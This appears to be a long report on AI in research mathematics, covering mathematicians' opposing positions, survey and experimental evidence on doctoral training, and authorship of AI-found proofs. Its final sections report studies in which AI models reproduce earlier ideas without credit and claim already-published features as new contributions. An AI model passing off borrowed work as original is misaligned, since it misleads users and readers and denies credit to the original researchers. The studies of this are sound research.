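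Some people outside the companies think society needs faster mathematics. Patrick Shafto, who presented a project on speeding up mathematics at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said in 2025 that problems can take decades or centuries to solve. He showed a slide on which the number of mathematics papers had stagnated over the past century while the life and technical sciences boomed. Antieau quotes Shafto and takes his argument seriously. He compares most academic mathematicians to the slow food movement, because they would happily spend months on a single paper. But science and engineering depend on mathematics, and he doubts that mathematicians can keep their place in society unless they use every available tool to help with its big problems.

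But Shafto's slide counts papers, which is the kind of proxy the medalists distrust. The need for faster mathematics is also a better reason to work on questions that scientists and engineers are stuck on than on the most famous ones. For example, a proof that idealised fluids can break down is unlikely to change how anyone designs an aircraft. When two companies solve the same famous problem, as Litt describes, the second company learns something about its model but adds very little to mathematics.

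### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) takes the strictest position on AI. It announced its founding on 12 September, the day after the declaration, and aims to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Mathematicians at all career stages run it collectively, and anyone can join for free. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. The founders set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

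By 21 October the AHM had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had made the optional promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). So about a third of the members have not promised to give up AI in their own research, and opposition to the companies unites the group.

The Association for Human Mathematics goes further than the medalists' argument. It says on its website that mathematical progress needs human expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully. It argues that automating the production and reading of mathematics therefore weakens the field, even if every result is correct. Its members also believe the AI industry chose mathematics to advertise its products without caring about the consequences. They mention the industry's effects on society, the environment and the economy, and say they don't want to be complicit.

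The last reason is moral and would hold even if a boycott achieved nothing. There is also a practical case for refusing, because companies have relied on mathematicians to vouch for their results, as OpenAI did in May with the unit distance result. Without them, OpenAI's announcements would carry less weight. Since October the AHM has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether.

Formal proofs weaken the practical case somewhat, because a company whose proof can be checked by computer needs fewer experts to vouch for it. Membership is only a public signature, as Actu Alt Plus notes, and it binds no journal or university. OpenAI, by contrast, has money and is funding a programme at the Simons Foundation. Calegari thinks mathematicians should put their effort into hiring, publishing and training, because they have much more control over these than over "trillion-dollar companies".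 The AHM's working groups deal with the same subjects, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

The AHM's position is further from that of some of the signatories. In his October lecture, Tao described a future in which AI tools help sustain the mathematical community, and he uses AI to maintain an online summary of his views. Strogatz wrote his post with ChatGPT. Both would probably be breaking the second promise if they were AHM members. Gowers and eight other mathematicians advise AI companies through the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

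### Where they agree and where they part

All of these people want humans to keep understanding mathematics, and none expects the profession to stay the same. Even Nguyen expects AI to disrupt a system that gives prizes and prestige to the first person to solve a difficult problem. Most of them also accept that AI has solved important problems. The AHM is more guarded, and in October it referred to manuscripts "purporting to contain solutions".

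They disagree on five main points:

1. Whether solving a problem is worth something apart from what people learn from it. Gowers and Tsimerman think that for many mathematicians it is, and the medalists treat it as a means. This is a difference in values, so no experiment will settle it.
2. Whether a truth is worth having if nobody understands the proof. Nguyen thinks so. The medalists see little value in it, though they might well make an exception for a theorem that an engineer needs.
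3. Whether the harm comes from what the companies do or from the technology. The AHM blames both and concentrates on the companies, while Litt expects most of the trouble to continue however they behave. If cheap models that anyone can run begin to solve major problems, Litt's view will gain support.
4. Whether there will be paid work for people who understand mathematics that machines have produced. Litt sees a growing need for them, and Tsimerman has stopped taking students. Hiring over the next few years should give some indication of who is right.
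5. How much influence mathematicians still have, and how they should use it. The AHM's members refuse to work for the companies, AGMAI's members advise them, and Calegari would leave them alone and reform universities and journals. The computer scientist Mark Braverman of Princeton objects to the way most people approach this question. To ask what will happen to mathematics is to treat mathematicians as spectators, argues Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, and he would rather they asked what they want to happen.

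## Whether AI solutions weaken the training of young mathematicians

The medalists' concern for students rests on an old belief that people become mathematicians by struggling with problems they can't yet solve. Since the declaration, mathematicians have published mostly testimony and argument about this. Researchers have run good experiments on how AI affects learning among schoolchildren, undergraduates and programmers, but apparently none with doctoral students in mathematics.

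### How a research problem trains a student

A doctoral student in mathematics spends several years on one problem or a small family of them. The supervisor usually suggests the first problem, which must be hard enough that the student has to learn something new, but easy enough that a beginner has a fair chance of finishing. It must also be open, because a thesis must contain new results. Supervisors therefore look for problems they can partly see how to solve, such as a theorem that ought to extend to a wider case, or a calculation nobody has bothered to do.

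The student's attempts then mostly fail. A typical attempt starts with a method that worked in an earlier paper. Some step breaks down, and the student tries to find out why, perhaps by building a small example in which the step is false. After a few months, the student knows what the method can and can't do and which examples are worth testing, though hardly any of this appears in the thesis. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) describes an apprenticeship in which students learn from failed attempts, from seminars and from people with more experience. They gradually learn to tell a technical obstacle from a conceptual one, and an interesting conjecture from a dull one.

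Gowers's childhood attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem shows the same process on a small scale. Here are the differences between successive cubes, with fourth powers alongside:

| | Cubes | Fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 | 1, 16, 81, 256, 625 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 | 15, 65, 175, 369 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 | 50, 110, 194 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 | 60, 84 |
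| Fourth differences | 0 | 24 |

Repeated differences of the cubes settle at 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1, or 3!, and those of the fourth powers settle at 24, or 4!. Gowers found by experiment that the differences of *k*th powers always settle at *k*!. The algebra for cubes shows why. The difference between successive cubes is (*n* + 1)³ − *n*³ = 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1, the differences between those numbers are 6*n* + 6, and the differences between those are always 6. Each step lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power, so the leading coefficients run 1, 3, 3 × 2, 3 × 2 × 1.

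Gowers wanted to show that none of the differences between consecutive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61 and so on) is itself a cube. The pattern of constant third differences could not have proved this, because every cubic polynomial has it, whether or not any of its values are cubes. But the attempt taught him how polynomials behave.

Gowers also notes that, at 11, he didn't know Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a problem can teach a great deal even if someone has already solved it, as long as the learner doesn't look up the answer. A chatbot would have mentioned Euler within seconds, and the investigation might have ended there. Still, this is one story, which Gowers calls a reconstruction from a few memory traces half a century old. He went on to win a Fields Medal, and other children may learn less from failing.

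AI could interfere with this kind of training in at least three ways. It could solve the suitable problems before students do, which researchers could measure by counting abandoned thesis projects. It could tempt students to skip the failed attempts, which researchers can test by taking the AI away and seeing what people can do alone. And it could make a mathematical career look pointless, so that people leave or never apply. Surveys can give an early sign of that, but admissions and hiring figures would be better evidence.

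### When AI solves the suitable problems first

Nobody seems to have counted the thesis projects that AI has overtaken. The best evidence is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three graduate students at MIT. It collected anonymous answers between 17 September and 8 October from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 per cent of respondents were graduate students. The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may well be overrepresented. The organisers warn against treating it as rigorous data. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700-odd papers on 6 October.

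The organisers also published about half of the written comments, chosen at random, and several describe problems lost or abandoned because of AI. One respondent's lab had agreed to work on a problem without using AI for ideas. A visiting graduate student heard the lab present the problem and later privately sent its head an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had seen collaborators' papers "killed" by AI work, for instance after the announcement of the non-sofic group in August. A third had backed away from at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a conjecture that a model would then solve in one go.

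Beginners may also lose projects they never hear about, and this less visible loss may matter more. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that extended an earlier result. The work gave the respondent a project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. A model could easily do those calculations today. If the older student had used one, the respondent would never have known there was a project to work on, even though nobody had stolen a problem.

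The fear of losing a problem can also make mathematicians more secretive. Respondents wrote that they now avoid discussing unfinished work, and one wrote that it is no longer safe to list open questions at the end of a paper. Litt had heard similar things from colleagues in August. By October the worry had spread to hiring. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, suggests that departments might for now accept research statements that don't mention future plans. Students learn a lot from hearing what other people are stuck on, so this secrecy harms their training even if no one ever uses AI on their problems. Some respondents stressed that AI had not yet affected their own research, and the fear of losing a problem may be much more common than actually losing one.

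In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, and against keeping problems unsolved merely to protect "a familiar way of working". Gowers's cubes support this view. If an old problem can teach as well as a new one, a supervisor could ask a student to prove a theorem that a model proved last month, without looking at the model's proof.

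But students want more than practice. Tarik Aougab of Haverford College writes in a guide for students that they hope to find a niche and add something to what people know. A rediscovered proof adds little, and it doesn't satisfy the usual rules for a thesis. Universities could change those rules, and Koberda gives them a reason to. A strong thesis used to be good evidence that its author had become an independent mathematician, but examiners can no longer rely on the document alone now that a model could have produced it. The October report recommends valuing the expertise that people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even where AI-generated work overlaps with them. If departments followed that advice, students would lose less when a model proved their result first, though it would probably still hurt. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) reports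 that 86 respondents chose "very unhappy" and six chose "very happy" when asked how they would feel about AI solving a problem they had worked on.

### Experiments on learning with AI

It is easier to test whether people learn less when AI helps them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then everyone took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Some also had an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The rest had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and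 it gave hints instead of answers.

During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and the students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised with only books, while the tutor's users did about as well as that group. So the guardrails removed most of the harm, but the tutor's large advantage in practice led to no measurable gain in what students could do alone. Many users of the ordinary chatbot had asked for the answer. They also didn't think they had learned less, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how AI has affected their learning.

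Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults learning something closer to their work. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Participants who used it to ask about concepts did better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may just have been more curious.

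AI has also done well as a teacher. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) studied 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class through active learning, which usually works better than lectures. The median gain on tests was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the students spent less time learning. The instructors had designed the tutor carefully, giving it worked solutions and telling it to take students through one step at a time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they don't measure how much the students remembered later.

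These results are reasonably consistent. People seem to learn less when AI does the part of the task they were supposed to learn, and they can learn a good deal when it is designed to make them do that part. Koberda draws a similar distinction between productive and premature offloading of mental work. Most mathematicians would call it productive to let a computer calculate a long integral, but only for someone who already knows what integrals are.

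The harm probably extends to doctoral students, because a student who copies a proof misses the same sort of practice as a teenager who copies an answer, but the figure of 17 per cent doesn't carry over. The Turkish students spent a few hours on standard topics, while a doctoral student works for years and is trying to learn which questions are worth asking, a skill no exam in these studies measured. Doctoral students are also more motivated and better able to notice when they aren't learning. On the other hand, the chatbot in Turkey got about half of the problems wrong, which gave students much more reason to think for themselves than a 2026 model does.

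Guardrails are also harder to build for research. The tutors in Turkey and at Harvard used solutions that teachers had supplied, but a supervisor has no solution to an open problem. A model that could solve the problem might be set up to give hints without revealing the proof. Nobody appears to have tested this on research students, and it would work only if they did not ask for the proof in another chat.

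Trained people can lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before they started using AI. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign anyone at random, so something else may have changed between them. If AI caused the drop, supervisors who hand their own calculations to AI may eventually have less to teach.

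Like the experiments, the comments in the MIT survey describe both harms and benefits. One respondent sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step, and finds that each time makes the next argument harder to work through alone. Another gets stuck much less often, but has missed obvious observations because they weren't among the model's suggestions. Some read papers faster because they no longer have to wait for a meeting with their supervisor, and others spend the hours they save on the larger structure of an argument.

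*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) cites research that may explain what the first of these respondents is losing. Shepherd and van de Sande watched undergraduates, graduate students and professors read mathematics that was new to them. The professors more often checked their understanding, persisted through confusing passages and made up examples. Someone who asks for a summary at the first confusing passage gets less practice at all three.

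### What happened to Go players

Go offers a precedent for mathematicians who hope to learn from superhuman machines. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

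That is good evidence against the idea that people stop improving once a machine is better than they are. It is weaker evidence that the players understand more. A player can memorise an opening that a program rates highly without knowing why it works, and because the researchers used a program to score moves, successful imitation counts as improvement. The players were already professionals, so the study provides little evidence about how a beginner becomes one.

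Go also differs from mathematics in that players have to compete without help. A professional may train with a program all week but has to find the moves alone in a match, so players who have relied on the program instead of learning from it soon find out. Mathematicians are rarely tested this way. A student can use AI at every stage from the first idea to the final draft, and may not be tested alone until the thesis defence. Go therefore gives some support to optimism about AI in training, but mainly for students who regularly have to work without it.

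Go is less reassuring about morale. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, explaining that even the best player in the world would now face an opponent "that cannot be defeated". Many other players carried on, since people still enjoy watching humans play each other, but few people watch mathematicians.

### When the career looks pointless

The most striking numbers in the MIT survey concern the future. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the past couple of months, and 69.9 per cent said that it had gone down. Only about 9 per cent said it had gone up, according to Romero, who took several other figures from the survey's charts:

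- 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 10 per cent felt more motivated.
- 76 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post in the United States, and 7 per cent expected it to become easier.
- 55 per cent disliked using AI for research, and 31 per cent liked it.

Many use AI anyway. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about how they pay for a subscription, 62 per cent said they pay at least partly themselves. Some wrote that they felt they had to keep up with their peers. One respondent refuses to use AI because they think a PhD is the wrong time to hand over one's thinking, but has noticed that students who use it have more publications.

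Romero calls this "what a dying field looks like", which is too strong, as Romero partly concedes. The survey asked whether people had become more or less likely to stay in mathematics, but not by how much, so someone whose chances fell from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Many people with doctorates in mathematics left universities even before these developments. The survey also came just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and opinions may have changed since, though OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably didn't make people more optimistic.

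In the written comments, many respondents worry mostly about money. One describes a university administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI tokens for a professor. Another points out that today's professors proved themselves before AI, and wonders how a hiring committee will recognise talent when a model can reproduce an applicant's papers.

Senior mathematicians often answer that people will still have to explain and absorb what the machines prove. The survey covered this work under the name "proof digestion", which includes giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. More than half of the respondents would not want a career in which that was the main creative task, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. DeepTech also reports that respondents' favourite parts of mathematics were understanding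 a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with problem-solving third. Most of them therefore seem to share the medalists' values but don't want the job that those values appear to leave for them.

Some don't believe that explaining machine proofs will be a job, since they can't see who would pay thousands of people to do it, or why AI wouldn't soon do it as well. Others think that reading a proof gives them a poorer understanding than finding one. One respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. It is safe to cross, but a person who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge had to stand there. The respondent grants that nobody ever rediscovered every proof alone, but says that in the past one could usually find somebody who had walked through the valley and ask them.

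Some respondents felt differently. One wrote that pushing the frontier forward had been exciting but was never the point: "I just wanted to know". Another was relieved that publishing may count for less, and a third thought that mathematics would survive but attract different people. These are probably minority views among those who answered, but the people who hold them come from the same generation and departments as the rest.

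There don't seem to be any admissions or job figures yet that could settle whether people are leaving mathematics. The first students to apply since the Navier–Stokes announcement are doing so this autumn and winter, and they won't start until 2027. Even then, a drop in numbers would be hard to attribute to AI, because universities were already short of money. Separating the effect of AI will require comparing mathematics with subjects under similar financial pressure.

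In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a dialogue with Koberda, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University reports that PhD students hear from social media, their peers and some famous professors that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they can. He thinks this is wrong and that people will go on doing mathematics for money. But such talk could do damage even if it is wrong, because a department that loses its students for a few years can't easily train later ones.

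### Advice to students and departments

Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, has published a good deal of advice for these students. The tone of one guide, *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026), is sympathetic and a little angry. Aougab is frustrated by distinguished mathematicians near the end of their careers who are relaxed about the profession disappearing, and by role models who spend more time feeling sorry for themselves than mentoring. The guide does not urge students either to use AI or to avoid it. It first recommends dividing their time between the fundamentals and whatever may become the new fundamentals. Aougab recalls that computer algebra systems made many calculations obsolete as research, yet nobody took that as a reason to stop teaching integrals, and practising them had been useful. Aougab thinks the time and space to think about mathematics most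 need protecting, and could even accept the end of the profession if something like a universal basic income gave more people that time.

In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026), who teaches at Télécom Paris, answers someone who was wondering whether to choose a different career. Madore admits that the whole community is extremely concerned and makes no promises, but is sure that computers can't understand things on people's behalf. This offers little reassurance about earning a living.

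Other guides are more practical. Siktar (2026), in *How to welcome LLM use into student research mentorship*, tells students to record which models they use as they work, so that they can easily disclose it later, and thinks mentors have a duty to set the rules. A group of symplectic geometers wrote Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They accept AI as a tool but insist that mathematicians decide which questions are important, and they acknowledge that their guidelines may soon be obsolete.

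Departments have been slower, at least according to their students. More than half of the survey's respondents thought their department wasn't doing enough about AI, according to DeepTech. The most prominent attempt to change this was a summit on doctoral education at Harvard on 17 and 18 September, which began the day the survey opened. Dan Freed, Joe Harris, Mark Kisin and Melanie Matchett Wood organised the meeting of 24 established mathematicians. Litt took part, as did Bryna Kra, one of the drafters of the Leiden Declaration. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department, so they are not binding. Graduate students and postdocs spoke on a panel but did not share in the drafting, though most public statements about AI have given them less of a hearing.

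The most concrete published proposal for reform, by Glickenstein at the University of Arizona, would give students regular occasions to work without AI, as Go players have. AI would normally be kept out of timed qualifying exams, which students must pass before starting a thesis. The exams would require more than rehearsed proofs. A student might have to find the first false step in a flawed proof or supply a missing assumption, and an oral examiner might ask what fails without one of the assumptions. In courses, students could use AI for explanations and examples if they disclosed it and checked the output. Glickenstein discloses using AI to draft the paper that makes the proposal.

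Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would judge students more by talks, discussion, oral exams and joint work than by papers alone. They also propose research labs where people think together and use AI with care, and they want to leave room for mathematicians who choose not to use it. Koberda would also train students both independently and with AI. Koberda argues that even directing a machine takes technical skill, because almost anyone can get a sophisticated proof from a model, but finding the mistake in one may take years of training.

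No one has yet tested whether these reforms produce better mathematicians, and all of them would take more of professors' time. A thesis examiner can read a paper alone but has to meet with the student to find out what the student understands. But one respondent to the MIT survey had noticed professors referring students to AI when the students wanted help from a person.

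## Who can be the author of a proof found by AI

The person named on a mathematics paper used to be the one who had found the proof, understood it, vouched for it, could answer questions about it and received the credit. When a model finds the proof, these parts of authorship can be divided, and some may belong to nobody.

### A proof that nobody understands

Suppose a hobbyist gives a model an open problem about networks, and overnight it produces a 40-page proof, along with a formal version that Lean accepts. The hobbyist understands the statement of the theorem but gets lost on the second page of the proof, and no expert has read it.

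| Part of authorship | Traditional paper | The hobbyist's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | The author, building on earlier work | The model, building on work that nobody has traced |
| Understanding the argument | The author | Nobody |
| Vouching for it | The author, and later a referee | Lean covers the steps, nobody covers the rest |
| Answering questions | The author | Perhaps the model |
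| Receiving credit | The author | Unclear |

Vouching for the proof is the part of authorship least affected, because Lean has checked the steps. The hobbyist might be able to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem, but not that the 40 pages match the code. Nobody could check the largest proofs by reading them, because even at one line per second without stopping, Alpöge's 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis would take more than six months.

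The model can probably answer questions about the proof, and may answer them well. But a new session has no memory of how the proof came about, so its answers would come from the same 40 pages everyone else has. Companies also keep replacing their models, and outsiders can't question an internal model.

A hobbyist who chooses a problem and pays for an AI to attempt it has some claim to credit, though not much if the problem came from a public list. Whoever later works through the proof and explains it does more of an author's job, even if the theorem is no longer new by then.

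Few real cases are this clear-cut. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité uses models heavily for research and sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes having two or three other models check a promising argument for mistakes before reading it critically. Someone who works like this still does most of what an author does, even when the idea came from a machine. So the machine's share of the proof probably matters less than whether a person has done the rest of an author's work.

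### Whether the hobbyist may sign

None of the main rules allow the model to be the author. arXiv ruled this out in January 2023 because, according to UKSG (2023), a British association for scholarly communication, a program can't take responsibility for a paper or agree to the server's terms. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same view that year. The rules differ on whether the hobbyist can be the author.

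arXiv is the most permissive. It allows authors to use AI as a tool, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, confirms, and everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they came about. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked a model's output (FlowingData (2026) quotes the post). The ban punishes carelessness, not a lack of understanding. So the hobbyist could apparently sign, but would risk a ban if, say, the model had invented some of the references. Adding a professor's name wouldn't reduce the risk, because arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, according to the CERN Courier.

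Journals and conferences are also increasingly asking for a statement about AI. De Bie (2026) reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* that the publisher Springer will require one with all new submissions by the end of the year. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offers authors a template in which they confirm that they have verified "the correctness and originality of all content". The hobbyist could point to Lean as evidence of correctness but has no way of knowing whether the ideas are original.

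The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* gives human authors sole responsibility for correctness and for complete citations. It says authors who can't trace their sources should admit this in the paper, so the hobbyist could comply by writing "I don't know where these ideas came from". But it also expects authors to take credit for their discovery, and the hobbyist discovered nothing. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the declaration insists that credit belongs to humans and mentions "the collective human labor behind a result". That seems to include the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from, and nobody can list them all on a title page.

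AGMAI, the group that advises AI companies, is stricter. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by its members, restates the norm that authors should understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The hobbyist fails the first two requirements. AGMAI has separate recommendations for proofs that nobody understands yet, but it addresses them to companies, so they don't cover a private person with a subscription.

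The participants in October's research summit at Harvard CMSA are more flexible. For larger groups, they suggest copying the laboratory sciences, where a paper can specify who did the analysis, the validation or the writing. When the roles aren't clearly separate, the authors "should collectively understand a paper at a granular level", and they remain responsible for it even if Lean or an AI reviewer has checked it. Under this rule, the hobbyist couldn't sign alone, but could sign with two experts who had each worked through half of the proof.

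The Harvard approach seems to suit AI proofs best, because it lets several people share the work of an author but still requires that somebody understand every part. It also changes who benefits later, because the participants want papers that use a result to cite whichever references help readers most. An expert who explained the hobbyist's proof well might therefore get most of the citations.

### "AI generated, human verified"

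Papers similar to the hobbyist's were already appearing in the summer, some of them by professional mathematicians. In *Where I Stand on AI*, Lazić (2026), of Saarland University in Germany, recalls mostly ignoring AI in mathematics until mid-May, believing it only touched unimportant problems. Then several colleagues began posting numerous papers on arXiv under the motto "AI generated, human verified". Others followed, and by August new papers were appearing every day. Lazić was most puzzled that some of the authors were otherwise admirable mathematicians.

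Lazić also describes how people make these papers. Someone asks one or more models to prove or disprove a conjecture, and after many hours has a draft. The person often isn't an expert in its methods, so another AI agent translates the draft into thousands of lines of code for a proof assistant. Once the code passes, a further agent writes the paper. The human steps in only after that, to polish the text and add some references.

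Lazić explains what is wrong with this by imagining a professor who gives a problem to a PhD student. The student solves it after months of struggle. The professor thanks the student, tidies the manuscript and posts it as sole author, with a note that the work is "student generated, professor verified". Lazić asks how this differs from the AI case.

Anyone who takes credit for a machine's idea misleads readers about their own abilities, as does a professor who takes credit for a student's. The professor also harms the student, whereas a model has no career to lose. Lazić expects this objection to the analogy and finds it ironic, because the people who raise it also write of their "conversations with AI". Saying openly that AI supplied the idea removes most of the deception, but it doesn't justify the byline. Lazić thinks that someone who only typed a prompt is not an author. The German Research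 Foundation's guidelines say that helping to draft a manuscript can justify authorship, and Lazić complains that people now treat drafting as enough by itself.

Lazić is a fierce opponent of AI and gives no count of these papers. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, went through all 152 new arXiv papers in classical analysis and representation theory from the week of 14 September. Fifty-three papers, about a third, reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Another eight reported using it only for things like language and figures, six stated that they had used none, and 85 had no statement. Many of the 53 may have used AI for a single lemma, so the count doesn't show how common fully generated papers are, but it does make it hard to dismiss Lazić's account as a few odd cases.

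### How missing attribution differs from plagiarism

The medalists mention attribution and plagiarism in one breath, but these are separate charges. An author fails to attribute by not naming the person who had an idea first. An author plagiarises by presenting someone else's work as their own. Suppose the key trick in the hobbyist's proof had already appeared in an obscure paper from 1987. The model could have arrived at it in three ways:

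- It worked out the trick independently. The hobbyist's paper still lacks a citation, but nobody has plagiarised. AGMAI's members ask companies to cite the earlier paper even in this case, as mathematicians normally do.
- It reproduced the trick from its training data, with no record of where the trick came from.
- It found the 1987 paper while searching the literature, used it and didn't mention it. If a person did this knowingly, most mathematicians would call it plagiarism.

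The disputed case is a proof that draws on the model's training data. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, calls this "automated plagiarism" because it results from how models generate text, without tracking which documents the words depend on, and not from anyone's intentions. Mossel also describes how it becomes hard to assign blame. A careful model doesn't claim a discovery and only reports, when the user asks, that it couldn't find the result by searching. The user then announces that the result is new, although neither has exactly lied.

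Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model derived an idea independently or reproduced it from its training data, because the large companies don't publish that data. Mossel would like them to release it in searchable form, together with the training code, the model and a full transcript of the session. IBM has shown that the first three can be released by doing so for its Granite models, but other companies have strong commercial reasons not to follow. Transcripts are the easiest to release because users can publish their own. They would also help show whether a model had accessed the 1987 paper but failed to mention it.

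Mossel supports the charge with an argument but no measurements. Other researchers have shown that models can repeat passages from their training data word for word. Mossel expects that they do the same with ideas, which is plausible but harder to prove. The charge is also limited when the result is famous. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, so a model could borrow only ingredients of the proof. Mathematicians also borrow many ingredients for their proofs, but they are expected to acknowledge them.

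The hobbyist should cite the 1987 paper in all three cases, and adding the citation is easy once somebody points out that it is missing. The distinction matters because an accusation of plagiarism is much more serious, and Dietterich's post makes human authors responsible for plagiarised content that a model produces. The hobbyist could therefore be guilty of copying a paper that they had never seen and had no good way to find.

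### How often AI borrows without credit

Researchers have begun to measure this, though mostly outside mathematics. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 specialists in natural language processing to examine 50 research documents written by AI. They generated 36 of these with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and took the other 14 from examples that two earlier projects had published to show what AI could do. They told the specialists to assume plagiarism and look for the source, whereas reviewers in earlier studies had judged the novelty of such documents without suspecting plagiarism.

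The specialists scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that the AI had combined much of the method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers whose work was the suspected source to check the high scores. Twelve documents, or 24 per cent, kept a 4 or 5. The figure was 36 per cent with the cases in which these researchers couldn't be reached. Five of the 14 published examples were among the 12. In one, the model had used an existing method and renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

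Software was little help in catching this kind of plagiarism. In a separate test, Turnitin, which many universities use to detect copying, missed all 36 deliberately plagiarised proposals. Language models detected about 89 per cent of such copies when they were given the original, but only 51 to 69 per cent when they had to find it themselves.

The study did not examine proposals by people with the same suspicion, which is an important gap. Some of those would surely have scored 4 or 5 as well, so the 24 per cent doesn't show whether AI borrows more than people do. Telling reviewers to expect plagiarism may also have made them too ready to see it, although checking with the original authors corrected some of that.

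Models often fail to credit an earlier paper correctly even when they are given it, so finding the paper is not the only difficulty. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three families of newer models. They chose research ideas that a known paper had already established, showed the models that paper, and asked for proposals. Of the 175 usable proposals, 137 acknowledged that the paper was relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the idea. Many proposals claimed some other feature as their new contribution, and in about half of those cases the same paper already contained that feature.

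Du and colleagues picked cases in which a model could easily go wrong, so these rates don't describe ordinary research. Their more useful finding may be that the fault can be partly fixed. When given the earlier paper and asked to revise, a model repaired 39 per cent of the faulty proposals, while a procedure that first compared each claim with the paper repaired 72 per cent. A company could run a check like this before releasing hundreds of proofs.

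The closest thing to a measurement of how often AI proofs match earlier work in mathematics comes from Paul Erdős's hundreds of problems. Volunteers keep a public register of AI results on them, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports its totals. The register listed 81 cases in which AI worked largely alone and nobody knew of a comparable result beforehand. In 24 of these, about three in ten, somebody later found comparable work in the literature. That number could rise as people keep looking, and it doesn't distinguish copying from rediscovery. The share is probably lower for famous conjectures, because experts usually know the literature on them well, while Erdős's questions are scattered across many obscure sources.

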